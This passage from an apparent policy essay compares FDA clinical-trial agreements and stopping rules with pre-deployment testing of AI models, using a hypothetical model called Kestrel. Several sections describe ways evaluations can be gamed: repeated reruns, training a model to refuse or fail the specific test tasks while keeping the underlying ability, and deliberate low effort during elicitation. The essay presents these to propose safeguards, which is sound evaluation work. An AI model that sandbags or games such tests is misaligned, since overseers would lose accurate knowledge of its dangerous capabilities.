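Doctors treat this second group mainly to prevent heart attacks and strokes, which take years to show up in a trial. In July 2009 Amarin and the FDA agreed on a quicker trial, called ANCHOR, that would measure triglycerides over 12 weeks. Triglycerides were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. Nobody had yet proved that lowering them with a drug prevented heart attacks in patients on statins. Partly to make up for this, the FDA required Amarin to begin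 a much longer trial, REDUCE-IT, that would count heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Amarin had to enroll half of the planned patients before the agency would consider an application based on ANCHOR. Amarin said this condition cost more than $100 million and caused a delay of over 16 months.

ANCHOR met every goal in the agreement. Triglycerides fell by 21.5% relative to the placebo group, and Amarin said it had shown this effect by April 2011. But other researchers were testing whether adding either of two older types of triglyceride-lowering drug to a statin benefited patients. In March 2010, the ACCORD-Lipid trial found that fenofibrate did not significantly reduce major cardiovascular events. AIM-HIGH, a 3,414-patient trial of niacin, stopped early because the drug was not working, and its investigators published the results in December 2011. The largest trial, HPS2-THRIVE, tested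 another form of niacin in a study of 25,673 patients and also found no benefit. Its investigators presented that result in March 2013, 16 days after Amarin had applied for approval. According to Rosebraugh, the drug had significantly lowered triglycerides in all three trials.

On October 16, 2013, the FDA asked a panel of outside experts whether it should approve the new use before REDUCE-IT was complete. They voted 9 to 2 against. Thirteen days later the agency rescinded the ANCHOR agreement, saying it no longer had enough confidence in triglycerides as a stand-in for cardiovascular risk. FDAnews' *FDA Pulls Amarin’s SPA for Vascepa Trial, Casting Further Doubt on sNDA* called the decision a surprise and reported that Amarin had already sharply cut its staff after the panel's vote.

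Amarin spent most of the next year contesting the decision within the FDA. FDAnews' *FDA Rejects Amarin's Appeal on Vascepa ANCHOR SPA* reports that the agency's Office of New Drugs at one point refused, on procedural grounds, to review an appeal. BioCentury's *Vascepa icosapent ethyl regulatory update* reports that Amarin filed an appeal in January 2014, lost, and then appealed to the Office of New Drugs, which also ruled against it. The last denial came in September. In April 2015 the FDA refused the application itself. It acknowledged that Amarin had run ANCHOR as agreed and met its goals, and told the company that the results of REDUCE-IT could supply the missing evidence.

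Amarin sued the following month for the right to tell doctors about the ANCHOR results. It did not ask the court to overturn the FDA's refusal to approve the new use, so the case did not test whether a judge would have upheld the agency's scientific reasoning.

REDUCE-IT, which followed 8,179 patients for a median of 4.9 years, succeeded. Of those taking Vascepa, 17.2% had a heart attack, a stroke or another of the events the trial counted, compared with 22.0% of those on placebo (Bhatt, 2018). The drug spared one patient such an event for every 21 treated. In December 2019 the FDA approved it for reducing cardiovascular risk in people with triglycerides of at least 150 milligrams per deciliter (FDA, 2019). According to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Approves Vascepa to Reduce Cardiovascular Risk* (2019), they also had to be taking as much statin as they could tolerate and to have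 either cardiovascular disease, or diabetes with at least two other risk factors.

### Did the exception work?

It would be easy to conclude that the FDA was wrong, because the drug turned out to prevent heart attacks. But the agency had rescinded the agreement over the endpoint, and REDUCE-IT supports its doubts about that. The benefit was similar whether or not a patient's triglycerides were below 150 a year into the trial. Bhatt concluded that at least some of the benefit may come from effects other than lower triglycerides. If the FDA had approved Vascepa on the strength of ANCHOR, it would have been right about this drug while relying on a measurement that had misled it about niacin and fenofibrate. (For the same reason, a good outcome after a model's release does not prove that its review was sound.)

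Amarin had serious objections. Both sides had known in 2009 that triglycerides were an unproven surrogate, so the uncertainty was not new in 2013. In May 2010, two months after the ACCORD-Lipid results appeared, the FDA amended the agreement and kept the endpoint. Amarin also pointed out that the three outside trials had tested different drugs, mostly in different patients. About 74% of the patients in HPS2-THRIVE had normal triglycerides.

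Amarin's best evidence was JELIS, a Japanese trial of the same fatty acid that Vascepa contains. Patients who took it with a statin had 19% fewer major coronary events than those on a statin alone. The FDA discounted JELIS partly because patients and doctors knew who was getting the treatment. It also noticed that triglycerides had fallen only 5% further in the treated group, too little to explain a 19% drop in events. JELIS therefore gave some reason to hope that Vascepa worked, but little reason to treat ANCHOR's triglyceride results as evidence that it did.

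On the science, then, the FDA seems to have used the exception properly. Two of the three negative trials, including by far the largest, reported after the May 2010 amendment. The agency gave its reasons and named the evidence that would change its mind. Amarin was already collecting that evidence because of a condition the FDA had set earlier. Patients waited six years for the approval, although doctors could legally prescribe Vascepa for the unapproved use in the meantime, and many did.

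The FDA handled the timing much less well. All three outside trials were already under way when it signed the agreement in 2009, so the two sides could have written down what a negative result would mean for ANCHOR. The FDA could also have warned Amarin when AIM-HIGH stopped in May 2011, six months before Amarin assigned the first REDUCE-IT patient to a treatment. The company had not yet paid for the enrollment its application required. The agency chose to wait for HPS2-THRIVE, which was scientifically reasonable, but Amarin was spending money on the old assumption in the meantime.

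The agency also took until April 2015, a year and a half after the rescission, to apply its new view to other drugs and withdraw approval for the comparable uses of niacin and fenofibrate. Until then, the makers of those drugs could promote them for a use that Amarin could not, even though the drugs had failed these trials.

### What governments and AI developers have agreed

The published terms of government testing agreements for AI deal mostly with access. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The memoranda also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks, and the institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement did not specify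 any tests or thresholds, or what would happen if the testers found a serious problem.

The executive order of June 2026 made the timing somewhat clearer by limiting early access to 30 days. But the government has kept its criteria secret, so a developer cannot learn from the public documents what result would satisfy it.

Britain's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is looser still, as it is not legally binding. The company and the government agreed to share technical information about the capabilities and security risks of AI, including with the AI Security Institute, but the memorandum contains no test plan or decision rule. Even the planned access depends on the US government's goodwill, as the White House showed when it asked developers to withhold new models from the institute.

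The private arrangements may be more detailed. Leaving some of the work open also makes sense, because someone looking for an unknown way past a model's safeguards can't list every attempt in advance. The FDA's agreements on clinical trials cover only the trials that will be the main basis for a claim that the drug works. An AI agreement could likewise fix only the few tests that decide a pass or a fail and leave testers free to explore everything else. If they found something alarming, they could invoke the exception.

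### A written agreement for Kestrel

Suppose Kestrel's developer wants a government institute to accept its biology trial before it recruits the 400 volunteers. A short agreement could settle most questions that would otherwise come up after the results.

| Subject | What the agreement would state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version of Kestrel, with its safeguards and tools; the developer may not retrain it during the trial without written consent |
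| Trial | 200 volunteers with Kestrel and 200 without, the software each group may use, and how much help with prompts they get |
| Success | Whether an attempt with one minor error counts, and how two graders will settle their disagreements |
| Decision rule | Kestrel passes if the whole 95% interval for the rise in success is below 15 percentage points |
| Exception | The institute's director may reopen the design only for a substantial scientific issue, with examples |
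| Procedure | Written notice, a meeting within two working days, a letter with reasons, and an appeal to someone outside the testing team |
| Effect | The institute accepts that the trial answers this question; it does not endorse the release |
| Record | Both sides keep a dated copy, and the developer publishes it with the results, leaving out dangerous details |

The line about the model has a parallel in drug trials. Some drugs depend on a diagnostic device to select patients, and the FDA warns that changing the device partway through a trial may count as a substantial scientific issue if the results become hard to interpret. AI developers change their products far more often than drug companies do, so this line would probably cause the most arguments.

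With such an agreement, a reviewer could not broaden the meaning of "carrying out" the procedure after seeing the totals, and a new grader would have to settle disagreements by the agreed method. The hard case is specialist software that makes Kestrel more dangerous. The director could clearly invoke the exception if the software came out during the trial, but the developer would have a fair complaint if the reviewers had overlooked software that was available all along.

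The institute should still be able to reopen the trial in that case, because the public should not carry a risk just because reviewers made a mistake. But the institute ought to admit the mistake in its letter and run the extra test quickly, perhaps at its own expense. Otherwise reviewers would have little reason to look hard for problems at the start, when they are easy to fix.

### Trials that last years and reviews that last weeks

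The FDA's timetable would be too slow for a model review. The FDA has 45 days to answer a request, which is longer than the 30 days of early access in the executive order. Amarin's appeals lasted most of a year, and in that time a developer may have replaced the model under review with a better one.

The institute and the developers could avoid this by agreeing on a standard trial for each type of danger before any particular model is ready. Each new model would then need only a short supplement covering its version, tools and safeguards. Similarly, the FDA turns down requests about study plans that its published guidance already covers adequately. The institute could also let several developers comment on a standard trial, which would make it harder for any one of them to negotiate an easy test.

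In another respect, the short timetable makes an agreement easier to keep. The ANCHOR agreement had to remain in place through more than four years of outside research. An agreement for Kestrel might have to last only a few weeks, so a discovery that justified reopening it would be less likely. The standard trial it was based on would have to last longer, and the institute would need to update that trial between reviews as models and methods changed.

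A bigger difference from drug trials is that an AI developer can train its model on the test. Drug companies write their own trial plans and know the endpoint years in advance, but knowing it doesn't help a pill lower anyone's triglycerides. If an AI developer sees the exact tasks, it can teach the model to fail or refuse them while leaving the underlying ability largely intact. The agreement should therefore fix the kinds of task, their number and the scoring, while the institute keeps the tasks themselves. The institute could deposit a sealed copy with a third party before testing, so that it could later prove it had not swapped in harder tasks. Kestrel's volunteer trial is less vulnerable to this kind of training than a set of hacking problems, but the developer could still train Kestrel to refuse questions about the specific stand-in procedure.

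An agreement with the FDA is valuable to a company because the same agency will decide whether to approve the drug. CAISI has no such power under the voluntary arrangements. Its promise to accept a test would not have bound the officials who used export controls against Fable 5. Unless Congress passes something like the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, an agreement with CAISI would make its report predictable but not the government's decision about the model.

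Even so, a published agreement would let outsiders compare the tests the two sides planned with the tests they ran. Drug regulation is a poor model for publishing these agreements. The FDA generally keeps its advisers' discussions of proposed trial plans closed to the public, and much of the detail about the ANCHOR agreement is public because Amarin went to court.

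## Setting rules in advance for repeating or altering tests

Agreeing on a test does little good if the developer can rerun it until its model passes. A reviewer who wants the model to fail can likewise keep trying prompts until one produces a failure. But testers often have sound reasons to repeat or change a test, such as a crashed server or a better way to draw out a model's abilities, so a plan that banned both would soon become unworkable. Drug researchers plan for changes before a trial starts by writing down when they will look at the data and what they may do in response to each result.

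The FDA's guidance for companies, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019), defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data from people in the trial. Researchers might stop the trial early, enroll more patients or drop one of several doses. "Prospectively" means they specify the details before anyone compares the treatment groups, and in nearly all cases before the trial begins.

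### Five looks at the same trial

Researchers usually call a difference significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time. That limit on the risk of a false positive applies to a single test. If researchers in a clinical trial test the data five times, after each fifth of the patients, and stop at the first significant result, the overall risk is higher because any of the five tests could give a false positive. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated that it is 14%. With ten tests it is 19%, and with a thousand it is 53%.

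Five looks at one trial carry a lower risk of at least one false positive than five separate trials on different patients, for which the risk would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. This is because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

Early trial results vary widely because they are based on few patients. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. About 40% of the way through, 45 of 143 patients in one group had succeeded, compared with 29 of 143 in the other, a difference that is significant at the 5% level. By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were so much larger that it was nowhere near significant.

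Cancer researchers in the 1970s often analyzed results from ongoing trials without a plan. Pocock and his colleagues surveyed the investigators of 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analyzed results while the trial was running. Of the 38 who answered a question about when they would stop the trial, 22 had no rule for deciding.

### Stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary sets how strong the evidence must be at each look at the data before researchers may stop the trial and declare success. The two best-known boundaries assume equally spaced looks. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives their formulas in terms of z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. At look k of K, Pocock's method stops the trial if z is above a constant c. The O'Brien-Fleming method stops it if z is above c√(K/k), with a different constant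 c, so its threshold is much higher at the first look than at the last.

For five looks and an overall false-positive risk of 5%, the constants are about 2.41 for Pocock and 2.04 for O'Brien-Fleming. The table converts them into p-values. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Look | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien-Fleming: stop if p is below |
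|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0225 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0413 |

Pocock's method is more likely to stop a trial early, but it makes significance harder to reach at the final look. Pocock applied it to a comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, with a p-value of about 0.039. This would have been significant if the researchers had planned only one test, at the end. With five looks, the p-value had to be below 0.0158, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

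The same result would have crossed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, since 0.039 is below 0.0413. Both methods are sound, but a researcher who chose between them after seeing the data could get either answer. The plan therefore has to specify the boundary as well as the number of looks.

O'Brien-Fleming boundaries increase the maximum sample size only slightly. In simulations reported in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one early look at the results raised it from 500 to between 502 and 519. The FDA estimates that one look halfway through, with this boundary, cuts the average size of a trial by roughly 15% if the drug works as well as its developers hoped. It cites PARADIGM-HF, a heart failure trial that researchers stopped at the third of three planned early looks because the drug's results had crossed the boundary.

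### What the FDA and ICH ask for

Under the FDA's guidance, researchers may stop for success only if the result crosses the boundary. They may take an extra look at the data because enrollment is slow, but they may not take the next look early because the last result came close to the boundary. The FDA allows some judgment if the plan describes the circumstances that might justify a departure and uses statistical methods that remain valid when one occurs.

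The rules for stopping a trial for "futility", meaning that it is unlikely to succeed, are looser. Researchers can usually treat them as guidelines, because abandoning a trial cannot produce a false claim that the drug works. Some plans make the futility rule binding and, in return, require slightly weaker evidence of success. If researchers then continue a trial that the rule required them to stop, the FDA will probably treat it as a failure whatever the final result.

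The FDA also recommends that only qualified people who are independent of the trial's management see early comparisons between the groups. Investigators who learn that a drug looks weak may make less effort to keep patients in the trial.

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, is also preparing guidance on adaptive trials. Its draft, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), has much in common with the FDA's guidance but puts more emphasis on restraint. It says companies should limit the number and complexity of the changes they plan and justify each one. If a trial's final size depends on an early result, anyone who knows the new size and the formula used to set it can work out that result. To guard against this, the ICH suggests allowing only a few possible sizes or keeping the formula in a confidential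 document.

Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that companies objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than fixed ones. They have a point, since a fixed design can also rest on a bad guess. Still, each planned change gives researchers another chance to make a mistake or learn something they should not know.

The FDA's notice for *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) marks the draft as not for implementation. ICH members adopted the final version of an annex on good clinical practice at their June 2026 meeting, but the Swiss regulator Swissmedic's account, *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026), does not list E20 as adopted in final form.

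### Five runs at the 20% threshold

Kestrel's cybersecurity criterion has a threshold of 20% success on simulated break-ins. Suppose that Kestrel's true success rate is exactly 20%, so that any pass is a false pass, and that each run uses 50 fresh tasks.

If a pass means an observed rate below 20%, which is 9 successes or fewer, Kestrel passes a single run about 44% of the time. The chance that it passes at least one of five runs is

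1 − (1 − 0.444)⁵ ≈ 0.95.

A developer that could rerun the test four times and report the most favorable result would almost always get a pass. But under the strictest decision rule compared earlier, which allows only 4 successes, the chance of passing is about 2% with one run and 9% with five. A strict rule therefore helps a great deal but does not make unlimited reruns safe.

These figures assume the runs are independent. If the developer reuses the same 50 tasks, Kestrel will tend to solve the same ones each time. Extra runs will then improve its chances less and provide less information about how it would do on new tasks.

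The reviewers could allow for five runs by lowering the limit to 3 successes in each, which reduces the chance of at least one false pass to about 3%. But this wastes data, because a much safer model, with a true rate of 10%, would pass at least one run only 76% of the time. If the reviewers committed to all five runs and combined them, the strict rule would allow up to 37 successes in 250 tasks. The model at the threshold would then pass about 2% of the time and the safer model about 99%.

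Running 250 tasks may be too slow or expensive when each one is a long simulated attack. The reviewers could instead plan to stop after 50 tasks if the result is clear and otherwise continue to 100. Only a low score produces a pass, so a two-sided 5% test allows a false-pass risk of about 2.5%. The table compares four plans.

| Plan | Successes that pass after 50 tasks | Successes that pass after 100 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 20% | If it is 10% |
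|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | No early pass | 12 or fewer | 2.5% | 80% |
| Two looks, no correction | 4 or fewer | 12 or fewer | 3.7% | 82% |
| Two looks, Pocock | 3 or fewer | 11 or fewer | 1.6% | 71% |
| Two looks, O'Brien-Fleming | 2 or fewer | 12 or fewer | 2.6% | 80% |

(Successes come in whole numbers, so the corrected plans land slightly above or below 2.5%.)

The O'Brien-Fleming plan seems best for Kestrel. It is about as reliable as a single test of 100 tasks, and a model with a true rate of 10% has an 11% chance of finishing early. Pocock's plan raises that chance to 25%, but more of these safer models eventually fail. Under any of the plans, the developer may stop testing after a bad start and add safeguards, just as a drug company may stop a trial for futility.

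Whoever runs the test should not show the developer's staff the first 50 results until the test is over, unless the model has already passed or the tasks have revealed an urgent danger. Staff who saw the results earlier could adjust the model or its filters halfway through, and the two halves of the results would then come from different systems.

### When a rerun is allowed

The test plan should list the faults that cancel a run, such as a server failure, a broken tool, the wrong model version, or evidence that the model had seen the tasks during training. Someone who does not know the score should decide whether a listed fault occurred, and the replacement run should use new tasks.

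Testers should apply the same checks to every run, including those the model passes. A broken tool that lowers Kestrel's score is more dangerous than one that raises it, but the company's staff have little reason to look for it after a pass.

Every result should count, except those from canceled runs. The plan should specify how many runs there will be and whether testers will combine them, since adding runs until the combined score looks good is another way of taking repeated looks. The developer should also publish the canceled runs, with the reasons for canceling them, so that outsiders can see if all of them were fails.

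Retraining makes this harder. If Kestrel's developer removes dangerous knowledge from the model, the model should be tested again. But a developer could make five trivially different versions and submit each one. If the changes don't affect hacking ability, the chance of a false pass under the strict rule is again about 9%. The plan should count attempts at the criterion across all versions of the model. After a version fails, the developer should explain what it changed and why this should lower the score, and the next test should be larger.

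The drug industry's record on disclosing stopping rules is a warning for AI safety reviews. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* examined reports of 68 trials with planned early analyses and found that 24 did not disclose their stopping rules. Readers of those 24 can't tell whether the researchers followed a rule set in advance or invented one later. Under the current reporting standard, described in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, researchers should explain any early analyses and stopping guidelines. A system card could do the same in a few lines.

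### When better prompts or tools raise the score

A malicious user will keep trying prompts and software until something works, so a review should measure the model with the best methods its testers can find. If a new method raises Kestrel's score, the reviewers should not average the new result with the old one, because the earlier pass applied to a weaker setup and doesn't show what Kestrel can do with the new method.

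However, choosing the highest of several scores exaggerates what the model can do. The ICH warns of the same problem in drug trials, where picking the treatment with the best early results overestimates its effect. Suppose testers try five prompts on Kestrel, each with a true success rate of 10%, and use 50 fresh tasks for each. Under the strict rule, Kestrel has only about a 1.5% chance of passing with all five, so a reviewer who counted the highest score would fail nearly every such model.

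The solution is to split the tasks into a practice set and a test set that nobody has used. Testers try as many prompts and tools as they like on the practice set, choose the best combination, and run it once on the test set. Only the test set result counts toward the decision rule. The plan should fix the time and money available for practice, because a developer could otherwise lower the score by not trying very hard.

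The plan also needs a cutoff date for new methods, with one exception. If somebody finds a much better method after the cutoff but before release, the testers should run it on a reserved set of fresh tasks, and a fail there should override the earlier pass. The developer should not be allowed to rerun the test with weaker prompts.

### When a test is saturated

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability and all of its current hacking tests. To decide whether the model had reached the threshold for automated research, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within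 three months.

A survey of sixteen employees can pick up things that an automated test misses because they used the model every day. But it is a weak basis for ruling out a danger. The group is small and has an interest in the answer, and a different sixteen might have understood the question differently.

Replacing a saturated test can also turn a fail into a pass. Suppose Kestrel's successor completes 45 of 50 simulated break-ins. The reviewers decide the tasks have become too easy and write harder ones, of which the model completes 3. It now passes under the strict rule, although it can still do everything it could before. By making the tasks harder, the reviewers have in effect raised the threshold, even though the figure is still 20%.

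To prevent this, the test plan should state what score will trigger a replacement, for example 80% by any model. Reviewers would then start on the new test before a model that needs it arrives. They should run both the old and new tests on several earlier models, including at least one that they agree was over the threshold. If that model completes only 4% of the new tasks, 20% is far too lenient a threshold for the new test.

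Until the new test is ready, the reviewers should treat the danger as not ruled out and require the same safeguards as if the model had failed. If they instead dropped the criterion when its test became saturated, the most capable models would face the fewest tests. Requiring the safeguards would also give developers a strong reason to pay for replacement tests early.

### Early warnings

An early-warning trigger is a score below the danger threshold at which the developer must do more testing or prepare safeguards. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds" for this purpose. In its 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the danger threshold. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

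Kestrel's developer could run 50 hacking tasks on each version that it saves during training. Five or more successes would trigger the full test and a start on safeguards. The chance of triggering them would be about 98% for a version with a true success rate of 20%, 57% for one with a rate of 10%, and 10% for one with a rate of 5%. That many false alarms would be intolerable if each one blocked a release, but here each leads only to some extra testing and safeguard work.

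A low score on the short test should never count as a pass, because the developer will run the test many times during training and one of those runs will probably score low by chance. The finished model should therefore take the full test even if the short test has never raised an alarm.

The trigger must also leave enough time to act. If models typically go from 10% to 20% in two months and the safeguards needed at 20% take four months to build, a trigger at 10% is too late. The developer can estimate both periods from its earlier models and set the trigger lower if necessary. The developer should also name the person who must respond and set a deadline, since otherwise a team close to a launch could note the warning and not act on it.

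## Changing a criterion while a review is under way

Testers can plan for reruns, better prompts and saturated tests because they have dealt with all of them before, but not for a discovery that makes the criterion itself look wrong. If someone shows halfway through a review that the threshold is too high or too low, the reviewers must either apply a criterion they no longer believe in or change it when they may already know how the model scored.

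### Six steps for an unplanned change

The FDA's rule for rescinding a trial agreement, with its written reasons and its meeting, is a good starting point. A developer or government institute reviewing an AI model could take these steps before any material change:

1. Name the new evidence. Whoever proposes the change writes down what they have learned, when they learned it and how far it should move the criterion. A fresh argument about old evidence can count, but they should label it as one and explain why nobody made it earlier.
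2. Ask whether the evidence would justify the change if the result were unknown. The best way to find out is to put the proposal to people who have not seen the result.
3. Consider reliance. List who has acted on the old criterion and what the change would cost them.
4. Get approval from someone outside the release decision, whom the developer named before the review began.
5. Notify the people affected and give them a chance to reply, even if they have only two days.
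6. Record the reasons, with the old and new wording, the names of those who knew the result, and the verdict under both versions.

Suppose Kestrel's volunteer trial had gone a little worse, with 40 of the 200 volunteers succeeding without the model (20%) and 56 of the 200 succeeding with it (28%). The rise is 8 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 16.3. Kestrel fails because 16.3 is above its threshold of 15. But three weeks into the trial, the suppliers of an ingredient needed for the real procedure start checking their customers' identities. The developer estimates that these checks would stop a quarter of the people who could otherwise carry out the procedure. A 20-point rise in the trial would then be about as dangerous as a 15-point rise was before the checks, since 20 × 0.75 = 15. If the threshold were raised to 20, Kestrel would pass.

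The evidence is new and the argument is sensible, but the estimate of a quarter is weak because the developer made it knowing it needed a threshold above 16.3. The reviewers therefore ask three specialists who have not seen the result for their own estimates. If the specialists also estimate a quarter, the change has good support. If they think the checks would stop only one person in twenty, the threshold should rise to 15.8, and Kestrel still fails. Asking outsiders is more reliable than asking the reviewers to imagine that they don't know the score, which is hard even for honest people.

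When a developer loosens a criterion, it is easy to underestimate how much the public relied on the old one. If a criterion becomes stricter, the developer can add up what it spent on the assumption that the old one would hold. The public's reliance is harder to measure because it can consist of precautions people didn't take, which leave no record of spending. For example, a health agency might have put off buying new detection equipment because developers had promised not to release unprotected models above a certain level.

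The approver could be a board committee, a government institute or an outside evaluator, as long as their pay and prospects do not depend on the launch. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors could probably also approve changes to criteria if OpenAI gave them the authority.

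### The legal test for a changed position

United States courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it is unreasonable or has no rational basis. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court explained how this standard applies when an agency changes its policy. The case arose after the Federal Communications Commission began to treat even a single swear word on television as indecent.

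In The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along*, the law professor Erika Lietzan summarizes the test that courts apply when an agency changes its policy. The agency must show that it knows it is making a change, give good reasons for the new policy, and consider any "serious reliance interests" that the old one created. It does not have to convince the court that the new policy is better than the old one.

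The Court applied this test to the FDA in April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. Under a 2009 law, a company needs the FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product, and must show that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". Because that standard is very broad, the FDA published guidance on what to submit. According to National Law Review's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments (No. 23-1038)* (2025), more than 500 companies applied to sell a total of 6.5 million e-cigarette products. The FDA turned down essentially all the flavored ones because they were particularly attractive to young people. Two of the rejected companies, Triton and Vapetasia, challenged the decision.

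The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit sided with the companies in January 2024, and its majority called the FDA's conduct a "surprise switcheroo". The majority read the guidance as instructions that the companies had followed. The companies had submitted reviews of existing research on the benefits of flavored products. The FDA rejected these reviews as insufficient and wanted evidence comparing their products with tobacco-flavored ones, although it had never explicitly told applicants to run such studies. It had also called the companies' plans for keeping the products away from children "critical", but then did not consider those plans.

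The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling. According to Howe's *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*, the justices found the FDA's decisions "sufficiently consistent" with its guidance on three of the four disputed points, including the scientific evidence and the comparison with tobacco flavors. The guidance was heavily qualified, expressly non-binding, and contained no firm commitment about which studies would be enough, so the FDA had no change to explain.

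On the fourth point, the marketing plans, the FDA did not dispute that it had changed its position. It argued that the error made no difference, because it had since read very similar plans from other companies and rejected them too. The justices sent the question of whether the error mattered back to the appeals court.

The vague guidance left the companies guessing about which studies to run. It also defeated most of their case, because they could not point to a clear promise that the FDA had broken. Justice Alito, who wrote the opinion, described the FDA as "unable or unwilling to say in clear and specific terms" what applicants had to provide. Justice Sotomayor thought this was unfair, because in her view the FDA had reasonably let companies choose among several kinds of evidence. Lietzan considers the ruling unremarkable and believes that no company should expect the FDA to be bound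 by its guidance. But she also argues that an agency undermines the rule of law when it makes policy case by case, because everyone else has to piece the rules together from individual decisions.

Unfortunately, the test gives an agency's lawyers a reason to keep its statements vague, since the agency has to justify departing from a clear statement but not from a vague one. A future federal AI regulator would have the same incentive. The test doesn't apply to private developers, but a company that promises only to keep risk at an "acceptable level" benefits in the same way, because nobody can prove that it changed what it counts as acceptable. Outsiders judging a pre-deployment review should therefore count a vague criterion against whoever wrote it.

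However, the FDA's argument about the marketing plans suggests it would be useful for reviewers to routinely work out the verdict under both the old and new versions of a criterion, so that everyone can see whether the change altered the outcome.

### uniQure and the FDA's two reversals

The FDA has since changed its position twice on AMT-130, uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease. About 40,000 Americans have this inherited, fatal brain disorder, and no existing treatment slows it. Surgeons deliver AMT-130 directly into the brain in an eight-to-ten-hour operation.

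uniQure says the FDA told it in November 2024 that its early-stage trials could provide the main evidence for accelerated approval, in which the FDA accepts promising early results and requires confirmation later. To judge the long-term effect, uniQure would compare treated patients with an "external control", a group of similar patients from Enroll-HD, which follows people with Huntington's without giving them an experimental treatment. Because the trials had started years earlier, it was too late for a Special Protocol Assessment, and uniQure was relying on what the FDA had told it in meetings.

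In September 2025 uniQure announced its three-year results. The 12 patients on the high dose had declined by 0.38 points on a standard rating scale, 75% less than the 1.52 points for the matched patients. The low dose did not have a similarly significant effect. uniQure's share price more than tripled, and the company prepared to apply for approval early in 2026.

Then, on November 3, uniQure reported that the FDA "no longer agrees" that these trials were adequate as the primary evidence. Its shares fell from $67.49 to just over $26, according to BioSpace's *FDA Minutes Confirm Challenging Path Ahead for UniQure’s Huntington’s Gene Therapy*. Early in 2026 the FDA recommended a new trial in which randomly chosen patients would have sham surgery instead of the treatment. Many experts and patient groups consider this unethical.

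AgencyIQ's *UniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands* describes the FDA's serious scientific objections in detail. In March 2026 a senior official, speaking anonymously, accepted that the treated patients had done 75% better than the comparison group but disputed that "those people are a fair comparator". Huntington's progresses differently from person to person, and people who volunteer for brain surgery may differ from those in an observational study in ways that matching doesn't capture.

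The official also pointed to the trial's only randomized comparison, which showed no clear benefit over sham surgery during the first 12 months. That comparison involved only 26 patients (uniQure, 2026), so it could easily have missed a modest effect. But without a clear benefit there, the evidence for AMT-130 came almost entirely from the external control.

The two sides also disagree about what the FDA said in 2024. The official denied that the agency had ever promised to accept an external control, accused uniQure of lying about their discussions and called AMT-130 a "failed therapy". uniQure replied that the official's comments were "either incomplete or entirely incorrect" and did not fairly reflect the documents the two sides had exchanged. Publishing the minutes of the November 2024 meeting would probably settle much of the disagreement.

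Meanwhile, the FDA's leadership changed. Vinay Prasad ran the center that reviews gene therapies, and before joining the agency he had often criticized approvals based on ambiguous data. His last day was April 30, according to HDBuzz's *A Second Path* (2026). Commissioner Marty Makary, who had publicly disparaged a treatment that most observers took to be AMT-130, left under pressure in May.

On June 17 uniQure announced that the FDA now agreed the three-year data could support an application. The agency would still require a confirmatory trial, but not necessarily one with sham surgery. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*, called this another U-turn after the departures of Makary and Prasad.

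uniQure applied for approval in the United States and Britain at the beginning of September. Later that month its four-year results missed their primary endpoint, and the shares fell 41% in a day, according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026). HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* takes a kinder view of those results, calling them hopeful but complex.

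The FDA accepted the application for review on November 2, which does not mean it thinks the therapy works. It aims to decide by May 1, 2027, and tentatively plans to consult outside experts in public first. uniQure is preparing a confirmatory trial of about 200 people, about a third of whom will receive standard care instead of AMT-130.

Reasonable scientists could hold either of the FDA's positions. A sham-controlled trial would give a clearer answer, while accelerated approval would help dying patients sooner if the therapy works. But neither reversal seems to have followed from new evidence. The sham-surgery results dated from 2022 and 2023, and the weaknesses of external controls were already known, so the FDA could have raised both objections in November 2024. In June 2026 uniQure was relying on the same three-year results that the agency had found inadequate seven months earlier.

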